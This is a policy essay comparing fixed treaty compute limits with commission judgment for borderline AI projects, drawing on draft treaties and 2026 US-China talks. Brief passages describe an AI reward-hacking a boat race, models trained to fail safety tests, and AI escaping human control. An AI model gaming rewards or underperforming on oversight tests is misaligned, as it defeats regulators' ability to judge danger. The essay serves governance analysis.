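# Fixed treaty limits or a commission's judgment for borderline AI development

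## What is a borderline AI project, and who could rule on it?

An AI project is borderline when informed people can disagree about whether a legal restriction on AI development covers it. Such cases arise under any international agreement meant to stop or slow the building of more capable AI systems, because its drafters have to separate the work they want to forbid from the much larger body of ordinary AI work they want to allow. They can set a numerical limit in the text. They can also create a standing body to judge doubtful projects.

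Suppose a group of states has banned "frontier development", defined as building AI systems that equal or surpass the best in existence, and has also limited each training run to 10^24 arithmetic operations. (This figure is illustrative; the draft agreements have their own numbers.) A laboratory downloads a model that another company published before the agreement took effect. The model has 70 billion parameters, the values set during training that determine how it responds. The laboratory trains it further on about 2.1 trillion word fragments of text and worked problems, and stops at 9 × 10^23 operations, 10% below the limit.

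The laboratory's lawyers would say it complied with the agreement, since it carried out one training run and stayed under the limit. An inspector from another state could reply that the run started from an existing model, whose training should also count. If the first developer trained that model on 15 trillion word fragments, the earlier run took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the two runs together come to 7.2 × 10^24, seven times the limit. Someone else might test the model, find that it matches the best systems in the world, and conclude that this was frontier development regardless of how much computation it took. All three readings are consistent with the text, which does not specify whether a "training run" includes the operations used to train the model it starts from, or whether "frontier" is defined by computation or ability.

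A ban without a numerical limit has the same gap. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw what Casar called AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's...*, 2026). Under any such law, somebody would have to decide which systems are too powerful, and by what test.

### Compute, and how capability can rise without a large training run

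The operations in the example are floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of the kind that AI chips perform. Training compute is the total FLOP spent on setting a model's parameters. It is a quantity and not a speed. Chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second, so the total for a run is the number of chips, times the rate each one achieves, times the length of the run. For today's language models engineers often use a rule of thumb:

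training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how each parameter should change. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of the original run. The laboratory's own run would take a thousand chips about 26 days if each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second.

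A model's capability tracks its training compute only loosely, because developers have other ways to improve it. If the link were closer, measuring training compute would settle most disputes.

Post-training is any further training after a model's first large run. The first run teaches the model to predict text and leaves it with many unreliable abilities. Post-training makes them reliable, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It can achieve a lot with comparatively little compute because it builds on what the model has already learned.

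Fine-tuning is post-training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as chemistry papers or computer code. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/15,000 of the compute used in the original run. The gain tends to be narrow, but the drafters of an agreement may worry about exactly that kind of gain if it is in a dangerous field.

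In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student learns from worked answers that only an expensive model could have produced, so the cost of training it excludes most of the spending that made those answers good. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* warns that people use the word loosely for very different things, and prefers "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in a leader's slipstream. By its account, Chinese laboratories also adopt efficiency methods that American ones have already proven, buy similar practice tasks and datasets more cheaply, read published research and may benefit from theft. ChinaTalk estimates that they trail American laboratories by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 without drafting. That estimate covers all the channels together, so it does not measure the effect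 of distillation alone. But it suggests that the effect of a treaty clause on "distillation" would depend heavily on how its wording was read if the clause did not specify which of these channels it covered.

In inference scaling, the operator of a finished model uses more compute each time somebody runs it, for example by letting it reason longer or by having it make a hundred attempts at a problem and keeping the best. This changes neither the model's parameters nor its training compute.

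Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Because of it, a limit of 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models in its fifth year than in its first, even if every laboratory obeys it.

The categories overlap. The laboratory in the example did post-training. If it selected its data for a purpose, it also did fine-tuning, though on a much larger scale than the term usually implies. If a stronger model generated some of those 2.1 trillion tokens, the laboratory did distillation as well, and it could also run the resulting model with ten times the usual computing. A drafter who writes a separate rule for each technique must also say which rule governs a project that uses several.

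### Where a decision can sit

The two basic designs differ in when someone exercises judgment. Negotiators who set a fixed limit, also called a bright line, do so once, when they choose a number or a list. Anyone with the facts can then work out whether a project is within the limit. A commission is a standing body that the treaty creates, and its members judge case by case. They have discretion, the power to decide where the text does not settle the matter. In an actual agreement, the decision about a particular project can be made in any of four places.

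One option is for states to write into the treaty's main text that the compute used to train a starting model counts toward the limit. The laboratory would then know before it began that its project was illegal, and so would every other laboratory, including one that only wanted to correct a fault in an old medical model. To change the rule, the parties would have to amend the treaty, which usually means new negotiations and, in many countries, a new vote in the legislature.

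Drafters can instead put the number and the counting rules in an annex, a technical attachment that the parties can often change by a simpler procedure than amending the treaty itself. An annex still works by general rules. If the first laboratory to retrain an old model revealed a gap in the counting method, the parties could close it for later cases, but the existing annex would decide the first one.

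A commission rules on one project at a time. The laboratory, or more likely its government, would submit the training plan, and the commission could ask what the data contain, which abilities the developers expect, and how the model performs on tests. A project's purpose can easily count only under this arrangement. The treaty would still have to settle who sits on the commission, what majority it needs, and whether one ruling binds it in the next case. What happens while the commission deliberates may matter as much as any of these. If silence after sixty days means consent, a project can go ahead when the commission is deadlocked. If work may start only after approval, deadlock stops the project, so a state that can block a vote can block a rival's project.

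Last, the decision can fall to each state. If the treaty's text is unclear and no body has authority over its meaning, the laboratory's government decides, and other governments can protest. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules for treaties, requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms and in light of its purpose. It does not provide a judge for every dispute, so two governments could sincerely reach opposite answers about the same 9 × 10^23 FLOP run. States usually end up with this arrangement because they left a term undefined, and seldom because they chose it on its merits.

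A single agreement can use all four. The main text might prohibit frontier development and establish the commission. An annex might set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and require the commission to review anything above 10^23. States might supervise everything smaller themselves. The commission might also be able to grant a carve-out, meaning permission for a named activity that the treaty would otherwise prohibit. Under those terms, the laboratory's run, at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, would go to the commission. If the annex also said that a run inherits the compute of its starting model, the same project would count as 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and be illegal unless the commission granted a carve-out. The fixed part of a mixed design therefore also determines how much the commission gets to decide.

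Proposals for national legislation already combine fixed limits with discretion in this way. The chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams, they include a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, and government authority to block models after independent testing. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the AI frontier", as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes it. The length of that wait is fixed, but because the measure is voluntary, Anthropic itself judges whether a model advances the frontier.

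### The state of US-China talks in December 2026

No international agreement in force in December 2026 limits AI training, though governments have signed agreements on related subjects. In mid-November, the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on AI supply chains that deals with sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A limit on training would have little effect without the United States and China, which have so far agreed mainly to talk.

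The current talks between the United States and China took shape around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) and a channel through which each side could alert the other to serious incidents. The Chinese government's summary mentioned continuing a dialogue and keeping AI under human control. War on the Rocks (2026) treats the two steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other, in the tradition of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Neither step includes verification or enforcement, and neither restrains either country's AI development. The channel also has a borderline problem, since it was unclear, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to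 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, what kinds of incident would justify its use. In mid-November the channel was not yet operating, and Reuters's sources, cited by VOA, said communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest item on the agenda to a common way of recognising a dangerous model. But a government can share its test methods without promising to hold back any model that fails them.

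Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives his full wording. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover even a drone's choice of route, while the second might cover only the opening of a campaign. Neither government has said which operations count as major, or who would decide. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be...* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a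 commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

The evidence for the understanding comes mostly from the American side. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks contained it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency, Xinhua, which reported that Xi spoke in general terms about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. In November 2024, under President Biden, the two countries had reached a narrower understanding that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, an act both sides could recognise. "Major military actions" has no such clear boundary, and for now each government will interpret the phrase for itself.

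Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would take place. In an NBC interview about his talks with Xi in China, Trump called guardrails a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* ("Trump"), which credits Reuters.

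The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Elsewhere, the prospects for binding rules look mixed. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* refers to a recent setback in negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, a subject UN bodies have discussed since 2013. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group's leaders to adopt an AI safety "pact" in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the pact would take.

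## What are the arguments for fixed limits and for a commission?

Lawmakers have long faced this choice, which legal scholars describe as one between rules and standards. A road authority can set a limit of 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, or tell drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, which is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) treated the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge decides whether a particular driver went too fast. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a rule, and a ban on "frontier development" that a commission interprets case by case is close to a standard.

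### The cost of writing a limit and the cost of applying one

A lawmaker who writes a rule researches what speed is safe once, in advance. Under a standard, the lawmaker skips most of that research, but every driver then has to guess what a court would accept, and every court has to consider the question again. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to obey and apply. If thousands of similar cases will arise, doing the research once takes less work overall. If cases are rare or differ widely, a lawmaker who tries to settle them all in advance will put a lot of work into provisions that nobody ever uses.

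Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose that drafting a fixed compute limit, with proper counting rules, costs $60 million in studies and negotiation. Agreeing on a general ban and setting up a commission to interpret it costs $6 million. Under the fixed limit each project then costs $0.2 million, since the developer only has to count its operations and an inspector only has to check the count. Under the commission each project costs $2 million, because the developer pays for advice on how the commission is likely to rule, and the commission pays for tests and hearings. For n projects, the totals in millions of dollars are:

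fixed limit = 60 + 0.2n

commission = 6 + 2n

The two costs are equal when 54 = 1.8n, which gives n = 30 projects. With ten projects, the commission costs $26 million and the fixed limit costs $62 million. With a hundred, the commission costs $206 million and the fixed limit costs $80 million.

This assumes that one limit suits every project. If the projects fall into three kinds (for example, retrained old models, distilled models, and finished models run with more computing) and each kind needs its own $60 million of work, the fixed limit becomes cheaper only at the 97th project. Each renegotiation costs another $18 million, which raises the break-even point by ten projects.

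A commission's cost per case can also fall if it follows its own earlier rulings. If the first case costs $2 million and each similar one after that costs $0.8 million, the break-even point in the original example rises from 30 projects to 88. In effect, the commission gradually writes a rule and spreads the cost across its cases. But developers can rely on its rulings only if it publishes them in enough detail to show what decided each case, which is hard when the details are trade secrets.

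Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A laboratory that can check its plans against a numerical limit can quickly tell whether they are legal. Under a standard, an honest laboratory could guess wrong and either break the ban or abandon work that the commission would have allowed.

### What changes between states

A legislature sets a speed limit and courts enforce it, but the parties to a treaty usually have to check on each other and decide for themselves how to respond to a breach. A fixed number therefore has three further advantages in a treaty, though each is limited.

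One argument for a fixed limit on training compute is that it is easier to monitor. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, notes that developers can estimate training compute before a run and regulators can verify it afterwards. An inspector can check the declared total against the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, whereas judging what a model can do requires access to the model itself. But the same article notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates usually count only the final large run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning, so two governments could honestly report different totals for the same project. A fixed limit is therefore easy to monitor only if the treaty also specifies how to count compute, and the drafters could find the counting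 rules harder to agree on than the limit itself.

A numerical limit also gives rivals a shared stopping point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station had no special merit as a meeting place, but each person expected the other to think of it. Such an answer is known as a focal point. Two governments that distrust each other need a similar line, where each expects the other to stop and which neither can cross without both recognising it. "Do not build dangerously capable systems" would serve poorly as such a line, because each side could move a little further every year and deny that anything had changed.

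Schelling's own later reasoning counts against a compute limit, however. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he argued that "no gas" is an easier limit for enemies to keep to in war than "some gas", because "some" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. By that logic the natural focal point is a complete ban on new training. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is no more obvious than one of 3 × 10^24 until a treaty names it, and each revision weakens the expectation that the current figure will last. A commission can create focal points too. Two governments that would both rather have a settled answer than a dispute may accept the ruling of a body they agreed on in advance, even though it cannot force them to.

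The third advantage of a numerical limit is that it leaves less room for pretexts. Under a vague text, a government that wants to leave the treaty, or to get inspectors into a rival's data centres, could call the rival's latest project "frontier development", and nobody could show that the accusation was false. A government could also excuse its own laboratory by saying that its project falls short of the frontier. Under a numerical limit, outsiders with access to the records can check both claims against the amount of computation used. However, a developer whose run stops at 9 × 10^23 FLOP can still produce a model that defeats the purpose of the treaty, and its government can answer every complaint by saying that the project complied.

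A commission deals better with methods that fixed limits don't cover, because it can consider a project's purpose. If a laboratory discovers a way to make finished models much more capable without anything that counts as training, a limit on training compute permits the method until the parties amend the treaty. A commission with a mandate to prevent systems beyond the current frontier could rule against it at once.

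To judge borderline cases, the commission needs information that developers guard closely, including training methods, data and test results. Its members or staff would presumably include nationals of rival states. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would trail American ones by about twice as long without "drafting" behind them, which suggests how much a leader might fear another way for its methods to leak. Inspectors could reduce the risk by running tests on the developer's premises and reporting only the results. Other governments would then have to trust the inspectors, and also trust the commission's members to decide on the evidence regardless of what their own governments wanted. Rivals negotiating over such a valuable technology start with little of that trust.

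### Precision and delegation are separate choices

Political scientists and lawyers who study treaties have long distinguished the precision of a text from the power of a commission, though the comparison so far has treated them as opposites. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements by three characteristics, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Obligation is the degree to which an agreement legally binds states. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do or may not do. Delegation is how much authority it gives a third party, such as a court or commission, to interpret and apply it.

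An AI treaty could combine precision and delegation in four ways, even if it bound its parties equally firmly in each:

| | No outside body decides | A commission decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise text** | A limit of 10^24 FLOP with counting rules, which each government applies to its own laboratories | The same limit, with a commission that settles disputed counts |
| **Vague text** | A ban on "frontier development", which each government interprets for itself | The same ban, with a commission that decides which projects it covers |

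The table shows that some arguments for a numerical limit are arguments against leaving a vague text to governments. Governments can find pretexts most easily in the lower left cell, where there is neither a limit nor a judge, and adding either one would help. A commission can also have more or less authority. It might only host consultations between governments, or gather data and give non-binding opinions, or issue rulings that bind the parties. Binding rulings worry governments most, and drafters could give a commission much less power than that.

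How precise a treaty is and how much it delegates affect each other. *The Concept of International Delegation* observes that precision may be a sign that states have delegated little, since a body that applies a detailed text has less left to decide. A commission with authority over "disputed counts" is far weaker than one with authority over "frontier development", even if the treaty gives both the same staff and voting rules.

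*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when its details are set. If a commission published a forty-page table of limits before any laboratory started work, Kaplow would classify the table as a rule, although no negotiator wrote it. A treaty could also contain a very crude rule, or set up a commission that applied a very crude test. A detailed rule can therefore fit its purpose better than a standard that a hurried commission applies by looking at a single test score, despite the common complaint that rules fit badly and standards fit well.

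### When a number stops tracking its purpose

Any compute limit is a proxy. States that cap training runs want to prevent dangerous systems, and they count operations because danger is much harder to count. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law and AI, examines how such rules fail, and takes its name from a problem in AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to program than a reward for winning. The system learned to circle in one place, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly while it crashed into other boats, and it never finished the race. Governance misspecification is the legal version of this problem, in which lawmakers rely on a proxy and compliance with it fails to serve their purpose.

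A rule based on a proxy can be over-inclusive, forbidding things that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, or under-inclusive, allowing things that its purpose requires it to forbid. The article takes these terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. The 55 mph speed limit is both, since some drivers are safe at 60 and others are dangerous at 50. Schauer argued that such a rule can still be worth having, because "drive safely" is much harder to follow and enforce.

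A fixed rule can fail to cover much of what it was meant to control, as happened with the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wanted to control the digital copying of music and expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes. It wrote detailed requirements for "digital audio recording devices", but its definitions excluded music stored on computer drives. Digital tape never caught on. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a computer, the court held that the law did not apply, and acknowledged that any manufacturer could escape it by passing music through a computer first. The same problem arose with a 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons "in orbit" but did not cover Soviet missiles designed to come down before completing an orbit.

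Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011 with the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass another with a narrower definition.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that a compute limit can become both too strict and too loose over time. As computing gets cheaper, more university groups and small companies can afford runs above the limit, including many that pose no danger. Meanwhile, better algorithms allow runs below the limit to produce dangerous capabilities. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimated that algorithmic progress had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That estimate is now some years old, but if the rate held, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years after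 the treaty's signature would do what had taken 1.6 × 10^25 at the start, so a limit that was right at signature would be sixteen times too high.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* proposes, as one remedy, stating a rule's purpose in the rule itself and instructing interpreters to give effect to that purpose. This works well in a country with courts, but under a treaty without a judge, every government would apply the purpose clause for itself. If the clause can make a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP illegal under a limit of 10^24, the parties also lose much of the certainty they wanted from a numerical limit. If it can't, it does little to address borderline cases. A purpose clause is therefore most useful in a treaty that also creates a commission.

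A commission would also face misspecification, because it cannot observe danger directly and would have to rely on tests of, say, a model's skill at writing malicious code. Those tests are proxies too, and developers could train models to do badly on them. The commission's advantage is that it can replace a failing test without a new treaty, if its members notice the failure and agree on what to do. The Institute for Law and AI's article itself accepts that a regulator of frontier models almost certainly needs a proxy such as compute.

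### Which mistake is worse?

If a limit wrongly stops a harmless project, the developer loses time and money, and patients may wait longer for a drug, but the parties can add a carve-out the next year. If the limit wrongly allows a dangerous project, correction may come too late. Nobody can recall a model once copies have spread across the internet, and a system that escapes human control might prevent any correction.

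A short calculation shows how strongly this can tilt the decision. Let p be the probability that a project is dangerous, L the loss from allowing a dangerous one, and B the benefit given up by forbidding a harmless one. Forbidding the project is better on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

If L is 999 times B, this holds whenever p is above one in a thousand. On that assumption, states should set the limit low and accept that nearly all the projects it stops would have been harmless.

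People who doubt that AI could do irreversible harm will choose a much smaller L, and the inequality cannot prove them wrong. Even if L is enormous, a low limit is open to the objection that over-inclusive laws lose support. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to share a password or look at social media at work, and courts eventually narrowed it after prosecutors had brought cases on the broad reading. States can simply leave a treaty. If a very low limit drives out a country with leading laboratories, the treaty misses every dangerous project in that country. Whoever sets the limit has to include the probability of this when estimating the damage done by stopping each harmless project.

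Errors can also overturn the earlier cost comparison. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that each missed project does $100 million of damage, and that the fixed limit misses one project in twenty and the commission one in fifty. Expected damage then adds $5 million per project under the fixed limit and $2 million under the commission, so the commission is cheaper for any number of projects. If the two error rates are swapped, perhaps because the commission is poorly informed or reluctant to offend a powerful member, the fixed limit becomes cheaper from the twelfth project onwards. But $100 million is a tiny figure for a harm that might be irreversible. With a realistic figure, the costs of drafting and hearings hardly matter, and the comparison depends on which design lets fewer dangerous projects through. No treaty of this kind has operated, so there is no record from which to estimate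 either error rate.

### Does frontier AI fit Kaplow's assumptions?

Frontier AI seems at first to suit a commission. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and their projects differ enough that a ruling on one may be little help in deciding the next. Kaplow would expect standards to cost less than rules when cases are this rare and dissimilar.

The number of cases depends on what the treaty covers, though. A great many companies and universities can afford fine-tuning. If each such project needed a hearing, the commission would face thousands of applications a year, and a fixed limit would be more practical. This is one reason why *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The threshold can clear the many small projects without a hearing and leave the few large ones for individual judgment.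 Like any fixed limit, though, it would also let through a small project that is dangerous.

Kaplow's argument about behaviour fits the developers less well, because it depends on people who might not know what the law requires and who comply more often when they can find out easily. A frontier laboratory can afford excellent lawyers under either system. If it wants to build the most capable model it legally can, a precise limit is useful to it mainly as a design target. An uncertain standard might restrain it more, since a laboratory that does not know how much the commission will allow has a reason to stay well below the likely limit. Or the laboratory might gamble that the commission will not dare to stop a project on which the laboratory's government has spent billions.

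Developers can also act strategically towards a commission in ways that a settled number prevents. They know far more than any regulator about what their models can do and what a restriction would cost them, whereas Kaplow's comparison assumes that everyone knows the costs of compliance. A laboratory could leave out the tests most likely to alarm the commission, or exaggerate the medical benefits of a project. Developers would lobby the negotiators of a fixed limit in the same way, but their opportunity would largely end when the parties signed, whereas with a commission they would get a new one with every case.

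The timing also differs. A court that applies an ordinary standard rules after the event, and only on the small share of conduct that leads to an accident or a dispute, which accounts for much of the saving. If a single dangerous project could do irreversible harm, the commission has to rule before training begins and examine every project within its remit, including those that would never have caused trouble. Prior approval keeps the case-by-case judgment but gives up most of that saving.

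Finally, Kaplow compared costs to society as a whole, as a single lawmaker might, but each treaty party looks at its own costs. A state with leading laboratories would bear most of the delay caused by a commission and most of the risk that secrets leak from its hearings, while states without such laboratories would share the protection and bear little of either. The first state may therefore insist on a fixed limit even if a commission would be better for the parties as a group.

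## What do the draft AI agreements fix, and who may change it?

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would cap AI training, and the most complete combine fixed limits with a body that can change them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international control of AI and asked at what point governments could no longer enforce them. Four contain numerical limits on computing, while the others focus on inspection methods and leave the limits unspecified.

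### A thousandfold range

Ananthi Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues proposed a single ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a ban with a licensing system below it. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes development that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from development that they must manage. He wants the prohibited work defined as precisely as possible, and relies on strong institutions to manage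 general-purpose AI, which has many grey areas.

Three of the four proposals also restrict clusters of linked chips based on their speed in FLOP per second. Drafters often use Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second, as a unit of speed. The table gives the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list, with speeds converted into H100s.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring of clusters above |
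|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, and post-training that raises capability | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

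Scher and colleagues' draft would prohibit a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size they give for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. Al Ramiah's regime would allow such a run, and under the other two proposals it would fall below the training-compute threshold for a licence.

The highest proposed threshold for banning training is a thousand times the lowest, and both appear in Miotti's work. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets it at 10^24 FLOP, and *A Narrow Path*, of which he is the first author, sets it at 10^27. If researchers knew how much training makes a model dangerous, the proposals would probably lie close to that amount. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows it, and ask readers to treat their numbers as guesses.

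Part of the gap comes from the bans' different purposes. Aguirre needs a ban only for the most extreme projects, because licensing covers everything from 10^25 FLOP upwards. MIRI wants to stop general AI from becoming more capable, so its ban has to cover work that companies already do. In both schemes, the ban starts at a hundred times the compute that triggers closer supervision, which is 10^22 FLOP for MIRI and 10^25 for Aguirre.

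Authors who fully agreed on what is dangerous could also propose very different compute limits if they wanted them to last for different periods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it falls a thousandfold in about 6.3 years (3^6.3 ≈ 1,000). If a ban at 10^27 FLOP is just low enough to keep out dangerous models today, it would have to come down to 10^24 by then to keep them out. A drafter who expected no revisions in that time would start at 10^24.

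The ban must also give inspectors time to catch a violation. The minimum time a cheat would need to break it is the limit on total training divided by the speed of the largest permitted cluster. Under *A Narrow Path*, a cluster running at the full 10^19 FLOP per second would take 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's speed limit, which is ten times higher, the same run would take about four months. If the training limit is lowered, the cluster limit must be lowered too to give the same warning, and small clusters are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can identify data centres of about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, whereas 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to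 detect smaller data centres.

Each number is therefore a guess about where danger begins, adjusted for how long the limit has to last and what inspectors can detect, so the procedure for changing it is at least as important as the number itself.

### Where MIRI's numbers come from

MIRI's limits appear in two drafts with very different procedures. One is the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Tentative Draft* states that its writers are not policymakers and not well versed in international law.

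Both the November draft and the book draft prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Governments must report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance. They must also declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the compute used to train strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. That margin has probably gone, because if methods improved threefold a year, as they estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve what took about 4.3 × 10^24 in August 2025.

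The lower limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall the published copies, but it can forbid large-scale improvements to them. Both drafts count all further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, so a laboratory that retrained a downloaded model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would use nine times the limit.

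The limit on clusters is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the authors assume that half of that speed goes into useful work, which brings the rate back to 990 trillion operations per second. For 16 chips:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

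An owner of 16 undeclared chips could therefore reach the reporting level in a week, but would need two years to reach the main ban. Scher and colleagues accept the one-week figure because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and they consider a two-year run impractical enough to deter people. By the same arithmetic, reaching 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training, would take 73 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could break the post-training ban on equipment that the treaty does not require it to declare. This would still be illegal, but other governments would have to learn of it from sales records or an informer.

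A lower limit on clusters would narrow this gap but be harder to enforce. The authors think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They chose 16 partly because lower limits looked infeasible and partly to leave hobbyists alone. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. According to a note in the book draft, 16 is twice the number the book described as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to come down to eight.

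Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely check whether a model meets that definition, so the drafts also use the numerical limits in its place. They presume that any development beyond those limits aims at superintelligence unless the treaty's technical body has authorised it.

### Fifteen members or two

In both drafts a council of governments oversees a technical body, which a director-general runs. The book draft calls the whole organisation the International Superintelligence Agency. The November draft has a "coalition" with a Coalition Technical Body. They distribute power as follows:

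| Decision | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council membership | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, who may admit others |
| Change to a limit | The director-general proposes, and a majority of members present and voting decides | The technical body proposes, and either member can veto |
| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency decides, and its silence for 30 days counts as approval | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing |
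| Carve-out | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a member vetoes |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Both members |
| Amendment of the articles | All parties must accept it | Both members of the council |

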